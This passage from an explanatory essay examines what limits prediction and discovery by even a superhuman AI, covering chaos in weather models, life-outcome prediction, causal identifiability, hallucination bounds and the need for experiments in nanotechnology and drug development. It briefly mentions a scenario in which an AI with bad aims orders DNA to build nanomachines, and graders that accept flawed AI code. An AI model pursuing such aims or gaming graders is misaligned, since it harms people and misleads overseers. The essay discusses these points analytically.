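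In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested six AI models of different designs. They ran forecasts with larger and smaller initial differences and measured how long the forecasts took to drift apart by a set amount. In the physics-based model, shrinking the differences extended this horizon by less and less, until it levelled off at 12 to 13 days. A different threshold would have given a different number of days. Some AI models showed no limit. Others did, but their early errors came from numerical noise, which vanished in two models when the researchers switched from graphics chips to ordinary processors. No AI model reproduced the whole process in a physically consistent way.

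Selz and Craig started all their forecasts from a single summer date. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) did the same with four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors in these models did spread to larger weather systems over time, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small-scale errors poorly.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Selz and Craig suspect the training data, because estimates of past weather contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in their tests. Such data don't show how a tiny error grows. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same gap in AI models trained on simulations without measurement errors. They blame the loss of detail in training data, which leave out small, fast processes and usually record the weather only every few hours.

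They think this loss of detail also explains why AI forecasts are so good. An AI model can learn the average effect of storm clouds on large weather systems without following each cloud, so errors in the clouds don't grow. When the team used a version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, its errors grew more like those in a physics-based model, but its useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Running 24 times as many steps may explain part of that fall. In a much simpler artificial system, though, networks given all the fine detail also made worse forecasts of the large-scale pattern.

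A model can forecast well without a butterfly effect, so the success of AI forecasts is not evidence that the real atmosphere lacks one. The evidence for the two-week limit comes from physics-based simulations. Selz and Craig pointed out in 2023 that a direct test would need a second Earth, identical except for one tiny disturbance. Most researchers expect a limit of two to three weeks for detailed forecasts, and it would be surprising if they were badly wrong, but they have not proved it as one can prove the limit for ideal pinball.

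### Predicting people's lives

Nobody has equations for a human life, let alone a measured value of λ, so social scientists have to test how predictable lives are by trying to predict them. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half the families, they also revealed six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. 160 teams used these data to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

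The organisers scored each team by how much it reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant no improvement. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller. The winning models, often complex, did only slightly better than a simple one that used four pieces of information. Different methods tended to fail on the same families.

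The shared failures suggest that better analysis of the same data would not have helped much. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what was missing from the data for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They divide prediction error into learning error and irreducible error. Learning error arises because a few thousand families are too few to show how thousands of circumstances combine. Irreducible error would remain even with unlimited families, because the survey left out something important, measured it badly or took place before it happened.

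This second kind of error is irreducible only for someone who has the same information, as with the urn whose balls differ in weight. A survey with better questions might predict grades more accurately, and a survey at age 14 would catch events that happened after one at age nine. The Challenge therefore shows the limits of one set of data and the methods that 160 teams tried on it. Nobody has shown that lives are unpredictable for every observer. Lives may well be chaotic in some respects, since a chance meeting can lead to a marriage, but the Challenge could not determine whether errors came from chaos or from a missing survey question.

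Forecasting contests on world events have the same problem. In the summer 2026 comparison described earlier, the best AI systems and a team of professional forecasters scored so closely that luck could explain the difference. Both may be near the limit of what anyone could predict, or both may rely on the same news and historical records and miss the same things. If scores keep rising as AI systems improve, then better reasoning was still possible. If scores level off, researchers would have to try giving the systems new kinds of information before they could attribute the remaining errors to chance.

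### Forecasts that change what happens

A storm takes no notice of the weather forecast, but people do respond to predictions about themselves. Suppose 900 people plan to visit a beach, and every two visitors in the published forecast persuade one person to stay at home. If the forecaster announces 900, only 450 will come. The forecast was correct until she published it. To find a number that will still be right afterwards, she has to solve:

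x = 900 − x/2

The answer is 600, because if she announces 600 visitors, 300 people stay at home and 600 come. Grunberg and Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that at least one correct public forecast exists in cases like this, as long as the outcome stays within fixed bounds and changes smoothly with the announcement.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas a reassuring forecast might have kept the bank open. Both forecasts would score perfectly for accuracy, but the first does far more harm. Many people would probably act on the forecasts of a superhuman AI with a good record, so training it only for accuracy would give it no reason to choose the less harmful forecast.

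Sometimes, too, no public forecast can be correct. For example, a stubborn man might read the stated probability that he will go to a party, then go if it is below 50% and stay at home otherwise. Any confident forecast will be wrong. The forecaster does best by announcing 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25, the same as for a fair coin. This proven limit applies even to an ideal reasoner who knows everything about the man, although she could predict him perfectly if she kept the forecast to herself.

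Most people are less contrary than this, and the beach forecaster's problem is more common. She could calculate the right number only because she knew how visitors would respond. She can learn this by publishing forecasts every weekend and counting the visitors. But if nobody has ever published such a forecast, she cannot learn it from old attendance records, however many years they cover.

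## What existing data cannot settle

The beach forecaster's old attendance records lacked the one fact she needed. People disagree about how much an ideal reasoner could work out from existing data despite such gaps.

### Three frames of a falling apple

One of the boldest claims comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that amounts to about four million bits, or yes-or-no signals. Scientists have ten years to study it before the next batch arrives. They come to think the signals are pictures of objects in five-dimensional space, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect. For the senders, who live much more slowly, hardly any time has passed.

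Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He calls it "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but one "under direct consideration", so he does not claim that three frames would prove the theory.

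He also accepts that data have limits. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and it gives no information about an unrelated quantity. But he thinks people are still far from these limits. Some arithmetic supports him. Twenty ideal yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility in a million, and one uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel webcam frame contains over seven million bits.

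A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputed the claim in 2023. The physicist takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would make Newton's theory of gravity a leading hypothesis and give Einstein's a fairly high probability. titotal grants that a superintelligence could work out from two frames that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions, and from a few more that it falls with constant acceleration. After that, each extra frame adds very little because it mostly repeats the earlier ones.

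In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but a webcam cannot detect this attraction between apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, with nothing else disturbing them, would each move about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. (titotal's distance is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a mistake with the apples' mass.)

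A viewer who knew nothing about the Earth would see two apples fall side by side without moving closer together, which looks like evidence against attraction. To explain the fall by attraction, the viewer would have to assume an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple. It would be simpler to assume that the ground pulls equally on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. To do so, astronomers relied on centuries of observations of Mercury, whose orbit drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and on photographs of starlight bending near the Sun during an eclipse.

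titotal illustrates the argument with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so anyone who deduced one from the pictures would have been deducing something that was not there.

Some of these objections have good replies. A photograph shows more than the apple's motion, since shadows and the bending of light in a drop of water also depend on physical laws. Yudkowsky imagines a reasoner with unlimited computing power that simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those that would produce its data. It could check which laws allow apples, grass and people who build webcams, and Newton's laws alone may not. Even if the apple were computer-generated, whoever made it would live in a world with some physics. Newton's theory is also not obviously simpler than Einstein's,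 because Einstein's equations are very short for someone who already has the mathematics of curved space.

Nobody can carry out this calculation, so nobody knows how highly the reasoner would rank general relativity. But Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner starts with every hypothesis that a computer could simulate, so it has the theory under consideration before it sees anything. The frames matter only if they make the theory more or less probable compared with its rivals. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, gives the change:

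odds after the frames = odds before × (probability of the frames under Einstein's theory ÷ their probability under Newton's)

Both theories predict the same pixels for the apple's motion, so the fraction is 1. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against Einstein's theory would stay the same after three frames or three billion. Any evidence would have to come from something else in the picture.

Yudkowsky's claim is therefore defensible if "under consideration" only means that the theory is on the list, but then the falling apple adds almost nothing. titotal's conclusion is more useful for judging what an AI could discover. An AI given the results of all the experiments that physicists performed could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than they did, but not without those results.

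### A limit on total error

Yudkowsky bases his optimism on a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. The method covers every process that a computer could simulate and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations start with an advantage. As observations arrive, processes that made them improbable lose weight, and the method predicts by averaging the processes' predictions according to their current weights. No real computer can do all this, but the method precisely describes one kind of ideal reasoner.

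Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor makes a limited amount of error in total, even if it goes on predicting forever. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, state the result in a form equivalent to this:

expected sum of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ K × ln 2

The sum runs over all observations and all their possible outcomes, K is the complexity of the true process, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The formula compares each forecast with the true probability, not with the outcome. In the urn example, it would limit the error from not knowing the share of red balls, but not the noise.

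A simpler case shows why such a limit exists. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules for a sequence of red and white balls, one of which is correct. Before each ball, the reasoner predicts the colour that most of the surviving rules predict. Each time the prediction is wrong, at least half of the surviving rules were also wrong, and the reasoner discards them. Because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, only the correct rule can be left after ten mistakes, so the reasoner will never make more than ten, however long the sequence is.

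This is encouraging for Yudkowsky's side. If a 1,000-bit program can describe the true process, the total error is at most 693, so the average error over a million yes-or-no predictions is less than 0.0007. The laws of physics seem to have a short description, and the bound holds for any process that a computer could simulate. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls the bound the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

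But the bound does not determine when the errors happen. The ten mistakes could all come in the first ten draws or be spread over ten centuries. Suppose a machine produces 1,048,576 red balls in a row and then only white ones. Because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, a short program can describe this sequence, so the total error will be small. But after more than a million red balls, the predictor will still predict red when the first white ball arrives. Making few other mistakes does not help someone who has staked everything on that ball.

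Hutter (2007) writes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that bounds on total error "give no guarantee on the next instance" after a fixed number of observations. Predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Hutter also notes that for most processes of complexity K, no predictor can avoid making a number of errors roughly proportional to K.

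A predictor stops making errors sooner if its past observations contain a lot of information about the process. Hutter gives the example of a camera that sends the same picture over and over. If the picture takes a million bits to describe, Solomonoff's bound allows about a million errors. A sharper bound that accounts for what the predictor has already seen allows only a handful after the first picture. But if the past observations contain little information about what comes next, the sharper bound is not much better than Solomonoff's.

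The bound also covers only predictions of further observations from the same source. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that a predictor can do well without identifying the true process. An ideal reasoner could predict a webcam's pictures of apples almost perfectly for a thousand years without finding out whether Newton or Einstein was right, because the answer would not affect its score.

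### One set of records, two explanations

A quantity is identifiable if the available kind of data would fix it, given unlimited amounts. Suppose that a hospital has the following records for every 100 patients with some disease:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 40 | 10 |
| Did not take the drug | 10 | 40 |

Eighty percent of patients both took the drug and recovered. The hospital wants to know how many patients would recover if it gave the drug to everyone.

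One possibility is that the drug works. Patients took it or not for reasons unrelated to their health, and 80% of those who took it recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Giving it to everyone would then lead to 80% recovery.

Another possibility is that the drug does nothing. Half the patients have a mild form of the disease and always recover, while the other half have a severe form and never do. Nobody recorded which form each patient had, but doctors could partly tell, and they gave the drug to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. Of every 100 patients, 40 are then mild cases who took the drug and recovered, and 10 are severe cases who took it and did not. The other two numbers match as well. In this case, if everyone took the drug, 50% would recover.

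The two explanations predict exactly the same records, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged, as it did for the two theories of gravity. An ideal reasoner that starts by thinking them equally likely will still think so after seeing the records of a billion patients. Its best estimate of the recovery rate will be 65%, halfway between the rates the two explanations predict, although neither predicts 65% itself.

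The records do limit the possible answers. Of the 100 patients, 50 took the drug and 40 of those recovered, so at least 40% would recover if everyone took it. Nobody knows how the other 50 would have responded, but if all of them had recovered, the total would be 90%. The recovery rate with the drug therefore lies between 40% and 90%, and similar reasoning puts the rate without it between 10% and 60%. So the drug might raise recovery by as much as 80 percentage points or lower it by as much as 20. More records of the same kind would not narrow these ranges.

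### The causal hierarchy theorem

The drug case is one instance of a general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in dividing questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. An example of a question about seeing is what a symptom suggests about a disease. One about doing is whether aspirin will cure a headache, and one about imagining is whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

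The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues states that data from one layer almost never settle every question in the layers above. "Almost never" means that, of all the sets of causes that could lie behind the data, those for which the lower layer would settle everything have a total probability of zero, like the chance of hitting one exact point with a dart. Bareinboim and colleagues note that someone who can only express questions about a lower layer can't make up for this with more computation or more data. The theorem therefore applies to an ideal reasoner as much as to a person.

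The theorem still allows observation to settle some questions about causes, and in the drug case observation at least narrowed the answer to a range.

Experiments can show what happens when we act, but even a perfect experiment may not show what would have happened if we had acted differently. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an abstract example that can be applied to a drug trial. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone. Or half of the patients may recover only if they take it, and the other half only if they don't, so that it saves as many people as it kills. The trial would give the same result in both cases. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) explains that nobody can repeat an experiment on treated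 patients to see how they would have done untreated. If a superhuman AI gave the drug to a patient who then died, it might be impossible to find out whether the drug caused the death.

### What can break the tie

People do learn about causes from passive records, but they rely on knowledge that the records do not contain. If the hospital knew that disease severity was the only thing that could affect both treatment and recovery, it could measure severity in new patients and compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill. If the drug is useless, patients with mild disease will recover equally often with and without it.

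Researchers often express such knowledge as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their possible effects. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) worked out exactly which causal questions can be answered in such models. A superhuman AI could not answer more of these questions by reasoning better from the same graph and kind of data. But it might know more about chemistry or how doctors choose treatments, and so draw a better graph.

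Assumptions about the form of the causes can also be enough. Ibeling and Icard mention that passive data are enough to recover all the causes when there are no hidden common causes, every effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and the noise does not follow a bell curve. But they also prove that the assumptions needed to use experimental data in general to answer questions about what would have happened under different circumstances cannot be verified statistically. They conclude that causal inference always needs substantial assumptions.

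An experiment would answer the hospital's question more directly. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, mild and severe cases are equally likely to receive it. Treatment and recovery should then agree in 80% of patients if the drug works as in the first explanation, and in 50% if it does nothing. After only 20 patients, choosing the explanation that fits better would be right about 93% of the time, so a trial of that size would help more in deciding between the two explanations than the old records of a billion patients.

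Archives already contain the results of many experiments, some of them accidental. For example, a shortage may once have forced a hospital to withhold a drug from mild and severe cases alike. A superhuman AI could search for such accidents far more thoroughly than people have, and might settle causal questions that researchers think need a new trial. This would not help with an action nobody has tried, such as giving a new drug or publishing the first beach forecast, unless the AI knew enough about how the action works to predict its result.

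### Facts that appear once or never

Sometimes data cannot settle a question because they do not contain the answer. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), study this problem in language models, which learn to produce text from a large collection of documents. They distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which do not. The product of two large numbers is systematic, so a good reasoner can calculate it even if nobody has written it down. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives an example of an arbitrary fact, that *The Shining* came out in 1977. No rule determines that year, so a model has to learn it from its documents.

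We can estimate how many such facts are missing without knowing what they are. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 12 of them are of species she has seen only once. The chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 12%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 100 sightings at random and treating it as the next one. Its species would be new to her in 12 cases out of 100. This method is called the Good–Turing estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The total probability of everything not yet seen is called the missing mass.

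Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the facts in a model's training documents appear there only once. About 20% of the facts in new documents will then be missing from the training documents. A calibrated model assigns each group of statements roughly the probability that the group has in real documents, so about 20% of its output will be statements that were not in its training documents. The training documents don't show which of these statements are true. If the model invents a birthday for a person who does not appear in them, the date will be wrong about 364 times in 365. Almost a fifth of the model's statements will therefore be hallucinations, meaning plausible but false.

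In general, the theorem states that the hallucination rate is at least about:

share of facts that appear exactly once − calibration error − smaller terms

The proof assumes that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, in the version with the weakest assumptions, the bound's smaller terms grow with the number of documents. If the collection is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements, the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Where it applies, it cannot be made much stronger, because Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated algorithm that hallucinates at close to this rate. That algorithm would be a poor language model in other ways.

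The limit does not depend on the model's intelligence, but better reasoning could leave fewer facts arbitrary. A birthday that no document states might follow from a date of death in one document and an exact age at death in another. A superhuman AI could make many such connections, and only the facts that no combination of documents reveals would remain unknown to it.

The theorem also concerns models that produce statements in proportion to their probability. A system can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". It can assign each of 365 dates a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday and still not name one. A system that only repeated facts from perfectly accurate documents would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would give no probability to facts it had not seen.

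Whether a system learns to answer this way depends partly on how people score it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is better than the zero for "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the average score only when the system is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the system needs to be more than 90% confident.

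Declining to answer prevents a false statement but does not supply the missing fact. A biographer can leave out a birthday that nobody knows, but a doctor treating an unconscious patient who may be allergic to an antibiotic must either give it or withhold it. Without time for a test, either choice may be wrong.

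## Why some knowledge requires physical experiments

With half an hour to spare, the doctor could prick a little of the antibiotic into the unconscious patient's skin and watch for a reaction. The test works even if nobody fully understands allergies, because it shows how this patient's immune system responds. Thinking longer about the patient's file could only improve the estimate of how likely an allergy is.

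An experiment can decide between explanations that fit all the old data equally well, as a randomised trial would for the hospital's drug. It can also supply facts that follow from known laws but that nobody can calculate. For instance, engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel in a table, or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks, rather than calculating it. The example comes from Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building machines atom by atom. A reader quoted it in reply to *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, an essay about what an AI could build without experiments. Once engineers have measured the steel, they can calculate how any number of bridges made from it will behave.

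Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms in steel very well, but they cannot apply them exactly to a whole piece of steel because it contains too many particles. Even if each particle had only two possible states, a full quantum description of 300 particles could take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory, for example, tracks how densely electrons fill each part of a molecule and ignores most of the detail about how they move together, which gives fairly accurate results with far less computation.

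Every approximation leaves something out, and the omission may matter for one material but not for another. Suppose a simulation has predicted the strength of 200 steels to within 5%. An engineer can reasonably skip the test for another steel with similar ingredients. But if a steel contains a metal that was in none of the 200, the error may be much larger, and running the simulation again will only repeat it. The engineer has to check the prediction another way. A new experiment would work, but an old measurement, a slower and more exact calculation, or a proof that the error cannot exceed a certain size might also be enough.

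### A nanomachine that works the first time

People who write about AI have argued for years over how far a superintelligence could get without new experiments. Their usual example is molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that would build things by placing individual atoms or molecules. In a scenario that Yudkowsky has long used, a superintelligence works out which proteins would fold into useful parts and emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Someone mixes the proteins, which form a simple device that builds a better one. A few stages later, this process produces machines made of diamond-like material, without years of testing prototypes that fail. The AI in this story has bad aims, but a well-meaning AI that tried to build a medical nanomachine in one go would face the same technical problem.

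*Making Nanobots* argues that even a superintelligence could not make nanobots without physical experiments. Engineers can design a circuit board that works the first time because its parts have already been thoroughly tested. No such parts exist for non-biological nanomachines, so somebody would have to find out how the parts behave, build prototypes and record how they fail. An AI could start from living cells, which already copy themselves, but getting them to form a network that runs complex software would also be a huge research project. The essay accepts that an AI with good laboratories might eventually succeed.

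Theory in this field has sometimes advanced faster than testing. In the early 2000s the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, planned to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. As a first step, they wanted a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In their simulations of one design, the tool usually pulled the atoms off again as it withdrew. It failed four times out of five with a tip containing germanium, and every time with silicon. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time.

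An experiment could have shown which simulation was right, but the project's only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever imaged the individual atoms on the surface in question, so the team could not have seen whether the tool had worked. This obstacle was unrelated to the chemistry that the theorists had simulated.

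One small, underfunded project is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Drexler had also chosen diamond because it was a hard test case, so work with an easier material might have gone better. Defenders of the scenario also make several broader replies.

AlphaFold 2, an AI system far short of superintelligence, predicted the shapes of most proteins well. A commenter who had argued the point in 2008 recalled that people then thought even a superintelligence could not do this. This is a good reason not to call a problem impossible just because it looks complicated. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large database of protein shapes that biologists had already measured in experiments, and no database like that exists for nanomachines.

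The commenter had made a narrower claim, that a superintelligence could choose proteins that fold in especially predictable ways. A designer needs only one design that works, so she can avoid everything she cannot predict. She can also add a safety margin, as bridge builders do. This reply is persuasive if the designer can tell which parts are predictable. But in a field where nobody has tested anything similar, her belief that a part is predictable is also untested.

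Another commenter thinks people need so many experiments partly because they make so many reasoning mistakes. A mind that rarely made mistakes could combine thousands of weak clues from published results, and could check its methods by "predicting" measurements that are already on the internet. It might still run a few very well-chosen experiments. Real experiments are noisy and seldom rule out half of the possibilities, as an ideal yes-or-no answer would, but people probably do waste many experiments.

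These replies make it plausible that a superhuman AI would need far fewer experiments than people do. Nobody has proved that it would need any, since an untested design might work by luck. But neither the AI nor anyone deciding whether to let it try could be sure beforehand that the design would work.

### What holds back a fast thinker

In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described the obstacles more broadly in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and asked what would still slow them down. He listed five factors:

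- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might only help them build a bigger accelerator sooner.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the risk of harming people slow things down, and an AI with good aims would respect many of these limits.
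- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects the first four to loosen over time. For example, an AI might invent a way to use cells in a dish to learn what now requires experiments on live animals. He also thinks biologists could have made many discoveries sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

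Critics object that Amodei has not shown how tight these limits are. They say he mostly imagines AI systems somewhat smarter than the best people, whereas a much more capable system could put more thought into getting around one obstacle than our civilisation has put into any subject. Amodei replies that AI will keep getting smarter but that other factors will limit the effect. Both sides are guessing about methods that nobody has invented. The CRISPR example supports the critics, because for 25 years the main thing missing seems to have been an idea, but it doesn't help their case in particle physics, where researchers lack a measurement.

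*The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) applies a similar argument to practical skills. It argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that they have nothing to practise on for most skills. Programmers have left behind a huge amount of code, which is what a coding system has to produce, but negotiators and company managers have left mostly descriptions and advice. A model that learns from articles about a board game may write convincing advice but still lose when it plays.

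Reed argues that even a thousandfold improvement in how efficiently AI systems learn from data would not help if the relevant data do not exist. He doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because nobody can simulate customers whose preferences nobody knows. An AI company might also fail to notice that its simulated practice was useless. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. He concludes that AI systems will become superhuman at most jobs only by doing them in the real economy.

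The best objection to Reed is that a capable system might learn on the job very quickly, as intelligent people do when they move to a new country, and so need a few days of real experience instead of thousands of practice runs. Reed answers that researchers could not develop such a fast learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That seems too strong, because skills learned on one set of problems sometimes carry over to others. Treating descriptions as worthless is also too strong, since someone who has read about a hundred negotiations knows more than someone who has read about none. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess. Still, even the fast learner would have to spend its first few days on a real job, where its early mistakes would affect real people.

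### Instant thinking and a ten-year drug programme

A simple calculation shows how much slow testing can matter. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, of which three go on research and seven on trials in patients. If an AI does the research s times faster, the speed-up for the whole programme is:

speed-up = 10 ÷ (7 + 3/s)

If research were ten times faster, the programme would take 7.3 years, making it 1.37 times as fast overall. If research were instant, it would still take seven years, or 1.43 times as fast. Greater intelligence could speed it up further only by shortening the trials.

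Real figures are similar. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer-drug trials. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Insilico Medicine used AI to complete the early research on rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, in about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. Saving three years on a cancer drug that would otherwise take about 15 would make the whole programme only 1.2 times faster.

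The trials need not always take so long. Amodei blames part of the delay on bureaucracy, and a superhuman AI might find early signs in the blood that predict whether a patient will recover years later. If it cut the trials from seven years to three and a half, and did the research instantly, the programme would be 2.9 times faster. But someone would first have to show that the early signs predict recovery, which means following at least some patients for years.

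The calculation also covers only one drug. Fewer than 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials get through all three phases, so each success takes more than 20 attempts. If an AI chose candidates well enough to double the success rate, trials using the same hospitals and patients could yield twice as many useful drugs, though each would still take seven years to test.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

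There is some evidence on whether AI chooses better drug candidates, mainly from a 2024 analysis of the clinical record of companies built around AI, which ProMarket attributes to the Boston Consulting Group. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase I trials, which usually check that a drug is safe in a small group of people. Only 4 of 10 succeeded in phase II trials, which give the first real indication of whether a drug works. Among all drugs, about half pass phase I, and about 40% of those pass phase II.

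At the usual rates, 20 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through both phases, compared with 35 at the rates for AI-discovered drugs. That would usefully reduce the number of failed trials, but all of the improvement comes from phase I. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI has become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body. Success in phase II depends on whether the molecule acts on something that really drives the disease, and AI has not yet improved the odds of that.

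The sample is very small. If 4 of 10 drugs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and report many of the results themselves. The high rate in phase I may also reflect the choice of projects. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* think AI companies mostly work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

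Rentosertib is among the most advanced cases. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a phase II trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. Insilico has started a phase III trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several failures among other drugs, including REC-994 from Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which showed limited benefit.

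Takeda reports that another drug, zasocitinib, met its goals in phase III psoriasis trials, with results from nearly 3,000 patients. US regulators are due to decide on it in early 2027. The technology firm IntuitionLabs links the drug to AI, but its *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) states that no AI-designed drug had full US approval as of October 2026.

AI has therefore shortened the research before trials and may have reduced phase I failures, but it has not replaced any phase of testing. All the AI-assisted drugs reviewed in *Computer-aided drug discovery* reached patients only after extensive laboratory work, and the paper warns against treating these drugs as proof that AI improves success rates.

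### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Some laboratories now let software choose the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the system records current knowledge, picks the next experiment, runs it and updates that knowledge. The aim is to learn more from each experiment.

An invented example shows how much this could save. Suppose an oven has 1,000 temperature settings, and the yield of some chemical rises to a single peak and then falls as the oven gets hotter. Testing every setting would take 1,000 experiments. A program that compares two settings, discards the part of the range that cannot contain the peak and then repeats the process needs at most 15. A superhuman AI that knew a lot of chemistry might guess the best setting straight away. It would still need three experiments to confirm the guess, one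 at that setting and one on each side. (All this assumes perfect measurements and a single peak. Noise would require repeats, and a second peak could mislead the program completely.)

A-Lab, which combines AI with robots to make new inorganic materials, became famous in 2023. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that, since a correction in the journal *Nature*, nobody should describe A-Lab's result as the settled discovery of 43 new materials. A-Lab did make compounds it had set out to make, but researchers disputed how to interpret the results. An experiment does not settle a question if people cannot tell what the robot has made or whether it is new.

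These laboratories are good evidence that software can help choose experiments, but they learn by running experiments, so they cannot show that an AI could do without experiments. They also add a risk that chatbots don't have, since a wrong command to a robot can break equipment or waste scarce materials.

### Predicting what a cell will do

Models that predict how a cell will respond come closer to replacing experiments. If a model could predict what happens when a biologist switches a gene on or off, she could skip many slow laboratory tests. Several teams have trained large neural networks on measurements from millions of cells in the hope of making such predictions.

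Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested such models against very simple rules. They used data from an experiment in which biologists had boosted the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human cancer cells, then measured the activity of about 19,000 genes. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

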